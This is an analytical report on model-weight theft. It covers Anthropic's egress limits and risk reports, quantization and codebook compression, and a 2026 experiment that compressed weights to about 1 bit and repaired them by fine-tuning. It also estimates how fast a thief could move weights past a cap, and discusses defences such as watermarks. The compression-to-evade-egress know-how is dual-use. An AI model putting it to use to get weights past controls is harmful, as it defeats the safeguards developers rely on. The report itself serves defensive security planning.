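Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, egress limits are still among the ten measures. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted all the caveats without indicating which measures they apply to, so a reader can't tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness. In February, it had marked a redaction on only one measure, the rule about a second person's approval. Version 3.4 of the policy provides for outside reviewers who would see the hidden passages, but it requires such a review only when a heavily redacted report covers models that can automate AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

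The August report still excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use new kinds of attack. According to rud.is, Anthropic believes that no leading AI developer could withstand them, and it expects the problem to get harder because it keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies and because models are improving faster than defences. Anthropic has also been closing easier ways to misuse or copy a model, for example by checking customers more strictly, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Each new site also adds more outgoing connections for Anthropic to limit.

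How Anthropic releases its models affects how tight those limits can be. Greenblatt's argument works best for a model with few users. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited organisations, but it sells a model with identical weights and stronger filters, Claude Fable 5, to the public. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 too. Because the servers that hold those weights have to send out enough text for a mass market, restricting access to Mythos 5 does not allow a tighter cap.

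A stronger model used only inside the company has no customer traffic. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans in August to release the model it calls Model 2. If Anthropic kept that model's weights in separate data centres, the egress limit there would only have to allow for use by its own staff and automated systems, and much of what they produce could stay inside. Whether Anthropic has done this is not public.

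### Other developers and two known breaches

Published safety policies are a poor guide to whether other AI companies have egress limits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, finds commitments on model weight security in 11 companies' policies, but such commitments can be very general. Anthropic's 2025 policy calls for encryption, access management, monitoring and much else but does not mention egress limits, even though the company had them in place within days. Another developer could have a tighter limit than Anthropic's without having announced it.

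Overall security standards at the leading companies appear to be similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on the protection of models that companies use internally, puts them at roughly the third of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. Anthropic claims close to this for ASL-3, but excludes the insiders with the most access.

The article also describes a 2023 breach at OpenAI in which a hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. An egress limit does little to prevent this kind of theft.

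Anthropic had a different kind of breach in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and ended it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights. They used the model through an ordinary connection and received answers no larger than other users did, so there was no unusual traffic to trigger an egress alarm.

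## Quantization and lossless compression of weights

A thief can shrink the weight file before uploading it. The estimate of 200 days to upload 2 TB at 10 GB a day assumes an exact 16-bit copy. People who run models on their own computers and companies that serve models to customers routinely shrink the files to a quarter of that size or less, so that the models need fewer GPUs. The methods are public, and the smaller copy works without further training.

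Most of the shrinking comes from quantization, which loses some information. Lossless compression gives back the original numbers exactly, but saves much less.

### Rounding to a coarser grid

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values. The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values, called the grid. With *b* bits per weight, the grid has 2<sup>*b*</sup> values, so 4 bits allow 16 values and 2 bits allow four.

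*Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, gives the standard formula for the spacing of the quantization grid, which is the range of the weights divided by the number of steps. For six weights that run from −0.60 to 0.90, the spacing is 1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 at 2 bits. The formula also shifts the grid so that zero is one of its values, which makes the 2-bit grid −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

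| Original weight | Rounded at 4 bits | Rounded at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| −0.13 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average error | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The average error is six times larger at 2 bits, and half of the weights have become zero.

The file stores each weight's position on the grid, plus the grid's spacing, so that the computer can turn positions back into numbers. Usually 128 weights share one spacing, stored as a 16-bit number. This adds 0.125 bits per weight, so a "2-bit" model uses about 2.125 bits per weight.

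Rounding each weight separately ignores how the errors affect the model's output. GPTQ, a method from 2022, first runs sample text through the model (calibration). After rounding each weight, it adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error. GPTQ made 4-bit copies nearly as good as the originals, but it fails at 2 bits, and newer methods mainly use its result as a starting point.

### Codebooks

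A codebook is a short list of typical groups of weights. For each group in the model, the compressed file stores the number of the nearest codebook entry.

Suppose we pair up the weights above and allow 4 bits per pair, which is still 2 bits per weight. A 2-bit grid can represent 16 different pairs, but they have to lie where the grid lines cross, so (0.04, 0.22) becomes (0, 0). A codebook also has 16 pairs, but they can be anywhere. If many pairs in the layer lie near (0.05, 0.20), the codebook can include that pair and represent them more accurately with the same number of bits.

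Real codebooks are much longer. VPTQ's codebook, one of those Sukthanker and colleagues tested, has 65,536 entries of eight weights each. An entry's number takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. The codebook itself takes up about 1 MB, which is small compared with a large layer.

Sukthanker and colleagues measured the gain on the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. At 2 bits per weight, simple rounding left a squared error equal to 25% of the weights' squared size. The best possible choice of four values reduced this to 12%, and a codebook of eight-weight groups reduced it to 8%. The theoretical minimum at 2 bits is just over 6% for weights that follow a bell curve, so codebooks already achieve most of the possible improvement.

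AQLM (2024), which adds together entries from several codebooks, made the approach well known. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that AQLM's accuracy on a small model fell sharply when weights were compressed below about 2 bits each.

### Lossless coding of 16-bit numbers

The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, works like scientific notation. It has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent, which gives the number's rough size as a power of two, and seven for the digits. For example, the weight 0.04 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁵. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but most weights in a model are of similar size and use only a few of them. A lossless coder gives short codes to the common exponents and long codes to the rare ones.

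In three open models that *ZipServ* (2026) examines, the seven most common exponents cover over 95% of the BF16 weights, and an exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information. The sign and mantissa barely compress, so each weight still needs about 10.6 bits, which limits lossless compression to a factor of about 1.5. Practical methods come close to this limit. For example, *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) losslessly compresses weights to about 70% of their original size. Better coding is unlikely to help much, because even a number drawn from a normal distribution holds almost 10.5 bits in BF16, according to *LCT* (2026).

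Lossless compression shrinks the hypothetical 2 TB model to about 1.3 TB, which cuts the time to steal it from 200 days to 133. The thief still gets an exact copy of the weights.

Lossless compression matters mainly for weights still stored at 16 bits, because quantized weights have less redundancy to remove. For weights in an 8-bit floating-point format, *To Compress or Not?* (2025) puts the limit near 4.67 bits per weight, which would bring the hypothetical model to about 580 GB. At 4 bits, there is little exponent left to compress. By a rough calculation, weights that follow a bell curve and are rounded to a 16-value grid carry about 3.5 bits each, so lossless compression might save another tenth.

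### Accuracy at 4 bits

Sukthanker and colleagues compared compressed and original versions of three models with 3.8, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The originals averaged 71 to 73 points on seven question-answering tests, and rounding to 4 bits with the best method lowered those averages by 1.3 to 2.3 points. The two smaller models lost more, 7.4 and 4.9 points, on maths and programming, where the model has to write out a solution. The 30-billion-parameter model, which has a mixture-of-experts design, lost nothing on these tasks.

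A developer can avoid most of this loss with quantization-aware training, in which the model trains with its weights rounded to the 4-bit format and learns to work with them. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward. It released only the 4-bit weights and lists no scores for a 16-bit version, so outsiders can't measure how much the rounding hurt performance.

DeepSeek also uses 4 bits for most of V4-Pro's weights, so a defender should plan on the 4-bit size. For the hypothetical model, that is 500 GB, which would take 50 days to exfiltrate under the cap.

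### Two bits and fewer

At 2 bits the choice of method matters far more. In the Microsoft study, every plain rounding method without extra training scored about 29% on question answering, the same as guessing, and zero on maths and programming. The best codebook method, at about 2.3 bits per weight, still scored 63% to 66% on question answering with the same calibration text. On maths and programming, the two smaller models dropped from 73 to 12 and from 43 to 10, while the mixture-of-experts model dropped only from 62 to 54. A second, smaller mixture-of-experts model did worse, so the design does not guarantee a good result. Calibrating on worked reasoning problems instead of web pages raised the smallest model's maths and programming score from 12 to 37.

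Results are more favourable for larger models. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a rounding method that searches for the best grid position for each weight instead of taking the nearest. It compares this method with GPTQ and with QTIP, a more elaborate codebook method, on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five multiple-choice tests.

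| Method | Bits per weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 79.0 |
| QTIP | 3.0 | 78.2 |
| GSQ | 3.1 | 78.0 |
| GPTQ | 3.25 | 77.0 |
| QTIP | 2.0 | 77.3 |
| GSQ | 2.1 | 75.6 |
| GPTQ | 2.25 | 57.4 |

The 2-bit GSQ score includes a light final adjustment of the grid spacings, without which it is 74.5. Multiple-choice tests also overstate how well compressed models perform, since picking an answer from a list is easier than writing one. The Microsoft results show how large the difference can be.

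The largest models that Dadgarnia and colleagues tested were Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which have a trillion parameters and are the closest match to the running example. Moonshot AI stores their weights at 4 bits each, or about 4.5 in practice. GSQ cut the K2.5 experts to about 2.1 bits and left the other weights unchanged. The smaller copy did about as well as the original in mathematics and better on a programming test, but fell from 89.3 to 76.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Dadgarnia and colleagues suspected the calibration text, which was mostly maths and code. With a broader mixture, K2.6 lost only 4 points on GPQA Diamond (87.2 to 83.2) and 2 on competition mathematics, and gained 1 on another maths test. They did not publish K2.6 results on other tasks because some of their evaluations were unstable. In earlier agent tests, the 2-bit K2.5 did about as well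 as the original on database, operating-system and shopping tasks, but worse at querying knowledge graphs and playing text adventure games.

A 2-bit copy of a very large model is therefore noticeably worse than the original, but still far better than most models anyone could train from scratch. It is also less pleasant to use. Sukthanker and colleagues found that their 30-billion-parameter model got stuck in repetitive loops at 2 bits, and its accuracy on hard maths problems fell from 72 to 41. A setting that discourages repetition raised the 2-bit model's accuracy to 63 and the original's to 77.

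The defender can't count on compression time to delay a thief much. Dadgarnia and colleagues needed 24 hours on eight GPUs to compress Kimi K2.5. Kimi K3 is almost three times as large, but a simpler method compressed it in about 40 minutes on eight GPUs, according to QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, the page of a free compressed copy. The copy stores the experts at an average of 2.5 bits per weight and takes up 899 GiB, or about 965 GB. Sending it out at 10 GB a day would take 97 days, compared with 156 for Moonshot AI's own file. QuantTrio checked that the copy loads and writes text but published no accuracy tests. Its 2-bit layers have a squared error of about 20%, which is closer to the error from simple rounding than from a good codebook, so the copy may well be much weaker than the original.

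There is little evidence from large models on compression below 2 bits per weight. Three-valued weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, need 1.58 bits each. Dadgarnia and colleagues tried them only on Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score fell from 73.7 to 63.4. Compressing further requires retraining the model afterward, as Brown and colleagues did.

### Models trained at very low precision

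Some developers train with three-valued weights instead of rounding the weights of a finished model. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has 2 billion parameters, was trained this way on 4 trillion tokens. According to *the existence proof*, a newsletter article by smallaimodel, it performs about as well as ordinary models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Its weights should take up roughly 0.4 GB, compared with 3 GB for an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters at 16 bits.

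OpenBMB, a Chinese open-source group, has extended the approach to 8 billion parameters. *BitCPM-CANN*, an automated summary of a forum post, reports 95.7% to 97.2% of full-precision performance across 11 tests. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible given the BitNet result.

*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a formula that treats lower precision as a reduction in parameter count, using models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. A developer could compensate for the lower precision by training a larger network, but that would offset part of the saving in file size. A trillion-parameter model trained with three-valued weights would have a file of about 200 GB, which a thief could copy in 20 days under the illustrative cap. The file would also be harder to compress further, because training would already have removed most of the slack that rounding exploits.

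The label on a low-precision model can overstate the saving. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) describes a "1.58-bit" version of a small Alibaba model in which only 82% of the parameters are restricted to three values. The rest, mainly the tables that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers, stay at 16 bits. The average is about 4.2 bits per parameter, so the file is less than four times smaller than the original, whereas 1.58 bits throughout would make it ten times smaller. In large models the average is much closer to the label, because those tables are a tiny part of the total.

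### Counting from the stored file

Compression ratios are usually relative to a 16-bit file. If the servers already hold the weights at 4 bits, a 1-bit copy is only 4 times smaller, not 16. For the hypothetical model, a 1-bit copy is 125 GB whichever file it came from, and takes 12.5 days to upload. Applying the 16-fold ratio to the 500 GB 4-bit file gives 31 GB and three days, which underestimates both by a factor of four.

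"4-bit training" doesn't necessarily produce a 4-bit file. Nvidia's recipe for it does much of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports using it at the largest scale so far, with a training loss within 0.4% of the 16-bit figure. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which follows a version of the same recipe, explains that the weights stay at 16 bits and that the training software keeps a master copy at 32. A company could have a 4 TB master copy, a 2 TB release copy and a 500 GB serving copy of one trillion-parameter model. The time a theft takes depends on the size of the smallest copy an attacker can reach or make.

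| Form of the hypothetical model | Size | Time at 10 GB a day | Measured loss of accuracy without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2 TB | 200 days | None |
| 16 bits, lossless coding | About 1.3 TB | 133 days | None |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 50 days | 1 to 2 points on question answering, models up to 30 billion parameters |
| 3 bits | 375 GB | 38 days | About 1 point, Llama-3.1-70B |
| 2 bits | 250 GB | 25 days | 2 to 5 points, Llama-3.1-70B; up to 4 points, Kimi K2.6 |
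| 1.58 bits | 198 GB | 20 days | 10 points, Llama-3.1-8B |

These sizes leave out scales and uncompressed parts, which add roughly a tenth in practice.

An egress cap based on the size of the 16-bit file loses most of its margin if an attacker steals a quantized copy instead. If a security team needs a week to notice a theft, the highest safe rate falls from 286 GB a day for the 16-bit file to 36 GB a day for a 2-bit copy. A busy service might need more than twice that to send its answers, even with good compression.

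### Larger and longer-trained models

These times would be too short if the best models were harder to compress than the ones researchers test. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) suggested they might be. It found that quantization does more damage to models trained on more text, possibly because they pack more information into each weight. Among models trained on the same amount of text, larger ones were damaged less.

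Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the explanation. They compressed hundreds of intermediate versions of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training, to 3 and 4 bits. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from compression stayed nearly constant through trillions of tokens, then jumped when the developers began to lower the learning rate, the size of the adjustment the model makes at each training step. Developers normally do this towards the end of training. In the 2024 experiments the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, so they could not separate the effect of more text from that of the schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained small models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and the damage after the final phase was about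 the same regardless of the amount.

Their evidence is stronger because it includes full-scale training runs, although it provides little information about 2-bit quantization. A defender shouldn't expect long training alone to make a model hard to compress.

Larger models don't seem much harder to compress either. *KronQ* (2026) compares three Llama 2 models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. With GPTQ, going from 4 to 2 bits raised perplexity from 5.6 to 274 in the 7-billion-parameter model but only from 3.4 to 5.2 in the 70-billion one. With the paper's own, better method, perplexity rose by 37% in the smallest model, 32% in the middle one and 43% in the largest. Brown and colleagues found that larger models seemed easier to compress.

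A developer could in principle train a model to resist compression, but it has a commercial incentive to do the opposite. Models that work well at 4 bits are cheaper to serve, which is why Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 for that format. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues offer advice on making quantization less harmful to a model's performance. Such improvements also reduce the number of bytes a thief has to move.

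## The 2026 experiment that compressed weights and repaired them by fine-tuning

A company that serves a quantized model has to run it in compressed form, so it can only use compression that leaves the model fast and accurate. A thief doesn't have this constraint, because after getting the file out they can expand it to full size and train the model until it works again. The time this takes doesn't count against the egress cap. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, Georgia Tech and the Center for AI Safety published an experiment on how small a stolen file could be if the thief was willing to repair the model this way.

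### Two small models

Brown and colleagues used two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compressed the weights with a codebook method, expanded them again, and fine-tuned the result, first on general text and then on instructions paired with answers. Fine-tuning after compression is harder for a company, because the corrected weights still have to fit the compressed format. A thief doesn't have to compress the weights again, so fine-tuning can change each one freely.

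The smaller model got 1 billion tokens of this repair training, equal to about 0.014% of the 7 trillion tokens Alibaba had originally used to train it. The larger model got only 50 million.

Brown and colleagues then tested both models on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, where guessing scores 25%. They also measured log loss on web text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The last column gives the score at the same number of bits for AQLM, a codebook method designed for models that run in compressed form.

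| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU after repair | Log loss after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 | |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 | 24.1 |
| | Random weights | 25.6 | 6.07 | |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2.55 | |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 | 60.3 |
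| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 | 34.0 |
| | Random weights | 27.4 | 6.0 | |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the small model's repaired copy lost only 1.6 points, while AQLM's copy did no better than guessing. At 0.58 bits, the repaired copy still kept about three quarters of the original's lead over guessing. The damage looks worse in log loss, which rose from 3.28 to 3.69 at 1.15 bits, meaning that perplexity rose by half.

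The rows for random weights are a control. Brown and colleagues gave these networks the same fine-tuning, and they scored about the same as guessing. The fine-tuning therefore did not teach the compressed models the answers to MMLU, and that knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. The control is somewhat weak, because the settings that suit a gentle repair are probably poor for training a network from scratch. A smaller intact model with a file of the same size would be a more demanding comparison. Brown and colleagues also list no scores for their compressed models before repair, so a reader can't tell how much of the result comes from the fine-tuning and how much from better codebooks.

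The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits per weight, repair gave almost the same scores as AQLM. At 1.5 bits, repair beat AQLM by 14.5 points, but the repaired model scored 48.5, which was 22 points below the original and 8 points below the intact 1.5-billion-parameter model. A thief would have done better to steal the small model, whose 2.03-bit file is less than a third the size of the larger model's 1.5-bit file.

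One possible explanation is that bigger, more capable models are harder to compress. The other is that 50 million tokens of repair training were too few for the larger model, which got about 1/90 as much per parameter as the smaller one. The second seems more likely, given what other groups have found about large models at 1 bit, but Brown and colleagues did not run the longer repair that would settle the question.

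### The claim of 16 to 100 times

The paper's abstract puts the achievable compression at 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". In the 2024 workshop version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika gave a figure of "up to" 16 times.

The lower figure is nearly right for the small model. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 shrinks the weights by a factor of 14, with a small loss of 1.6 points on MMLU. But the larger model lost 22 points when the same method compressed it by a factor of less than 11, so the loss was "minimal" only for the model with 1.5 billion parameters. A 1.15-bit file is also only 3.5 times smaller than a 4-bit one.

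The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. It comes from Llama-3-70B, which Brown and colleagues report compressing to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160 times smaller than the original, with a very low average squared difference between the original and compressed weights. They lacked the computing resources to repair this copy or test it on any questions.

A low squared error may not mean much here. For independent weights that follow a bell curve, the smallest possible squared error at *b* bits per weight is 2<sup>−2*b*</sup> of the weights' squared size. That is the 6% mentioned earlier at 2 bits, 25% at 1 bit, and 87% at 0.1 bits, where the file would preserve very little. Real weights have some structure that a codebook can exploit, but it would take a great deal to bring 87% down to almost nothing.

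The low figure may instead reflect the size of the weights, since Brown and colleagues do not say that they scaled their error to match. Larger networks usually have smaller weights, and the squared error on tiny weights is tiny even if the compressed file replaces them all with zero. This could also explain why error fell as model size grew in the Pythia family. Brown and colleagues found that drop surprising and took it as a sign that larger models are easier to compress.

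The 2026 experiment included some small Pythia models, which were repaired after extreme compression and evaluated by log loss. According to the paper's text, performance declines smoothly down to about 0.1 bits and then drops sharply. In the caption for the same result, the sharp drop comes at 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and the trend is described as less clear for the larger ones. Half a bit is the safer reading, and it fits the results for Qwen2-1.5B.

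### Tests at 1 bit and below

Other groups have tested how capable models are at these sizes, but they want small models that run quickly, so they don't expand the weights afterwards.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, compressed the main weights of seven models to a true 1 bit. They adjusted only the scaling factors afterwards, so their results are a rough guide to what a thief would have before a proper repair. Llama-3-70B's score on a set of simple tests fell from 79.1 to 61.8, compared with 25 for plain rounding to 1 bit. Scores fell further on harder tests. Qwen3-14B went from 69 to 39 on MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU, and from 90 to 50 on a programming test.

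These results are also better evidence than squared error that larger models lose less when compressed. On the simple tests, the 1-bit copies of Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 14, 13 and 8 points. Llama-3-8B lost 27 points, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 17. The larger of two Gemma models from Google also lost less than the smaller. If the trend continues to a trillion parameters, a 1-bit copy of a frontier model might need little repair, but that is a long extrapolation from 70 billion.

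As with the "1.58-bit" Alibaba model, the label overstates how much a fairly small model shrinks. Qwen3-14B went from 29.5 GB to 2.9 GB, a factor of 10 rather than the 16 the label implies.

Lee and Kim report in *LittleBit-2*, a method from Samsung, that Gemma-3 27B averaged 47% on five simple tests when compressed to 0.1 bits per weight. They call the model functional, but guessing would score about 35%. Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 23.7 at 0.1 bits per weight, while *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.1 for the original model. Gemma therefore retains some ability after 160-fold compression, but it loses too much for "minimal trade-offs" to be a fair description.

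Even these scores depend on having the original model available throughout training, because Samsung's method trains the small copy to imitate it. A thief working elsewhere would not have the original. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the first LittleBit method takes roughly 240 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a much larger model would take far more. If an attacker did this on the owner's servers, the owner would probably notice that the GPUs were in use.

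### Repairing a frontier model

The experiment doesn't show how much repair a model with a trillion parameters would need. If the amount of text needed scales with the amount of original training data, repairing DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 0.014% of its 33 trillion training tokens, or fewer than 5 billion. If it scales with the number of parameters, extrapolating from the experiment's 1.5-billion-parameter model gives about 1 trillion tokens, or 3% of the original training. Either amount is small compared with training a model from scratch, but the second would need a large computing cluster for some time, which a government or a big company could supply and a criminal group probably couldn't. The attackers best placed to repair a heavily compressed model are therefore the well-resourced ones that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard largely leaves out.

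Damage beyond a certain point might also take much more data to repair. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) deleted parts of models that process both images and text, then retrained them. With up to 45% removed, retraining on 5% of the training data restored over 90% of the performance that the full data gave. At 60%, the models needed much more data, and the paper compares retraining them to learning again rather than recovering. Deleting weights is different from storing them coarsely, so the 50% threshold doesn't carry over, but the drop in Brown and colleagues' scores below about 1 bit may have a similar cause.

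The choice of training text also matters. In *COMPACT* (2025), researchers removed 35% of a model with half a billion parameters and trained the rest on 900 million tokens of educational web pages. This did not improve its scores on MMLU or school mathematics, but training on the same amount of text written by the original model raised every score they tested. Brown and colleagues got good results with publicly available data, so a thief may not need the original model's output. However, their finding may not hold for every model.

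Brown and colleagues tested two Qwen2 models, neither of which has the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use. In *MoNE* (2025), researchers shrank OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, by 25%, and 2 billion tokens of further training brought it close to its original accuracy. That is mild compression, and the researchers used part of the model's own training data, which a thief would usually not have.

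A more important difference is that current models owe much of their skill at long reasoning and agent work to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Repair on web text and sample instructions might not restore these skills, and MMLU wouldn't show whether it had. Zhao and colleagues measured large losses on hard questions and programming, which suggests that the abilities a thief would value most are lost first.

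According to *1-Bit Wonder*, researchers disagree about low precision even in work unrelated to theft, with some finding almost no loss from training at very few bits and others reporting substantial damage below 6 bits.

For the hypothetical 2 TB model, the different levels of compression give these times:

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 10 GB a day | Best evidence that the copy works |
|---|---|---|---|
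| 2.03 | 254 GB | 25 days | 1 point lost on MMLU, Qwen2-1.5B, after repair |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 14 days | 1.6 points lost on MMLU, same model, after repair |
| 1 | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 17 points lost on simple tests, Llama-3-70B, without repair |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 7 days | 8 points lost on MMLU, Qwen2-1.5B, after repair |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 30 hours | 12 points above guessing, Gemma-3 27B, trained with the original's help |

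A defender who wants a margin for error should plan for about 1 bit per parameter, at which size a theft would take 12.5 days instead of 200. If the security team needs a week to notice a theft, the highest safe egress rate is about 18 GB a day. Compression affects any limit based on the model's size, including the hardware limit that *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The owner can only estimate how small a repairable copy could be.

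### Time and odds of success

Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression changes a thief's chances. They imagine that an attacker has got into the servers of a public AI service similar to GPT-4. The service inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the stolen data in ordinary answers to accounts that the attacker controls. Their formula is

time = (model size × compression ratio) ÷ (traffic per user × number of accounts × hidden share)

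They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, which is 3.6 TB, compressed to 1/32 of that size. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts out of 100 million daily users, and stolen weights make up a tenth of the data sent to each account. The owner has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day. They count any detection before the last byte leaves as failure, because they assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The probability that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds is therefore 0.999<sup>*T*</sup>.

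If the average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 KB, the attacker gets 30 KB × 200,000 × 0.1, which is 0.6 GB a day. The full 3.6 TB takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and the compressed file takes 188. Richer output makes the theft much faster:

| What the average user receives each day | Stolen per day | Uncompressed: time and odds | 32 times smaller: time and odds |
|---|---|---|---|
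| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
| The same and one image | 31 GB | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, 99.6% |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 607 GB | 6 days, 99.4% | 4 hours, nearly 100% |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 4 hours, nearly 100% | 7 minutes, nearly 100% |

The last three rows apply only if the servers holding the weights also send out the images, sound and video. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce other media and limiting the data that passes between them. Only the first row would then apply to the language model's weights, though the image or video model has weights of its own to protect.

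In the text-only case, the whole service sends out about 3 TB a day, so a thief who didn't need to hide could take the full model in little more than a day. The attacker's accounts receive 0.2% of the traffic, and a tenth of that is stolen data, or 0.02% of all traffic. Nearly all the delay comes from this small share rather than from the limit on total traffic. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the number of accounts and the fraction of their traffic that is stolen data, neither of which Brown and colleagues measured. They also assume that all users receive equal amounts, although some real customers receive far more than the average.

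The compression ratio is also optimistic for the attacker. A factor of 32 means half a bit per parameter, slightly below the smallest size at which any model's ability was tested. At the better-supported 1.15 bits, the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time. An ordinary 4-bit copy, which needs no repair, takes 1,500 days and succeeds 22% of the time. The attacker therefore keeps most of the improvement over 0.2% under a more cautious reading of the experiment.

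### The fixed chance of detection

A daily detection chance of 0.1% means the owner would take almost three years on average to notice an intruder. Brown and colleagues call this value highly situational. At 1%, the chance that the compressed text-only theft succeeds would fall from 83% to 15%, a bigger change than any plausible disagreement about compression would make.

The larger problem is that the chance of detection doesn't depend on what the attacker does. In this model, someone who steals 23 TB a day is no more likely to set off an alarm on a given day than someone who steals 0.6 GB, so a theft that takes minutes is almost certain to succeed. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the effect of increased activity on detection. They also leave out the computing work of compressing the weights on the owner's machines, which could give the attacker away.

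Few researchers seem to have responded to the paper directly. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a forum post about Rinberg et al.'s study on compressing answers, cites it in a footnote as an example of lossy weight compression. Unlike the paper, the post assumes that an attacker who takes data out faster is more likely to be detected. One commenter pointed out that an attacker who used the service's whole capacity for a day would cause every customer's request to fail, which someone would surely notice.

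If the risk instead grows in proportion to the data stolen, and is calibrated to leave the text-only case unchanged, the odds of success depend only on the size of the payload, not on how fast it leaves. Theft of the compressed model succeeds 83% of the time and theft of the uncompressed one 0.2% of the time in every row of the table, so images and video give no advantage. This assumption probably understates the attacker's chances, because a service that sends out more data also gives the attacker more traffic to hide in. The true odds probably lie between the results of the two assumptions.

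Compression helps the thief under both assumptions, because a smaller file means sending fewer bytes over fewer days. The paper's general conclusion is therefore more reliable than its figures. Under a hard cap, the 125 GB copy of the hypothetical model would take at least 12.5 days to steal, and that minimum doesn't depend on the detection estimate.

### Defences

Brown and colleagues tried three changes to the weights, the first of which was training a model to resist compression. Codebooks work better when the weights contain repeated patterns, so they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a successor to the small model, on 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix. The resulting weights took up 3 to 10% more space when compressed. The results were noisy, and the gains were clearest at the smallest sizes. For the hypothetical model, this would extend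 the theft from 12.5 days to between 12.9 and 13.8. They measured the gain only by squared error, so it is unknown whether a repaired copy would be any worse. A developer who applied the penalty throughout the original training might achieve more, but nobody appears to have tried this on a large model.

They also tested periodically changing the form of the weights without changing the model's behaviour, an idea Greenblatt had mentioned, and found it insufficient on its own.

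The researchers were most positive about forensic watermarks, which don't prevent theft but help the owner trace a stolen model. The owner makes small changes to the weights that encode a 128-bit message, such as the time and the server from which a copy came. If the model later turns up elsewhere, the owner can read the message, learn which site the thief got into, and perhaps take legal action. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single GPU, so each server could hold a differently marked copy.

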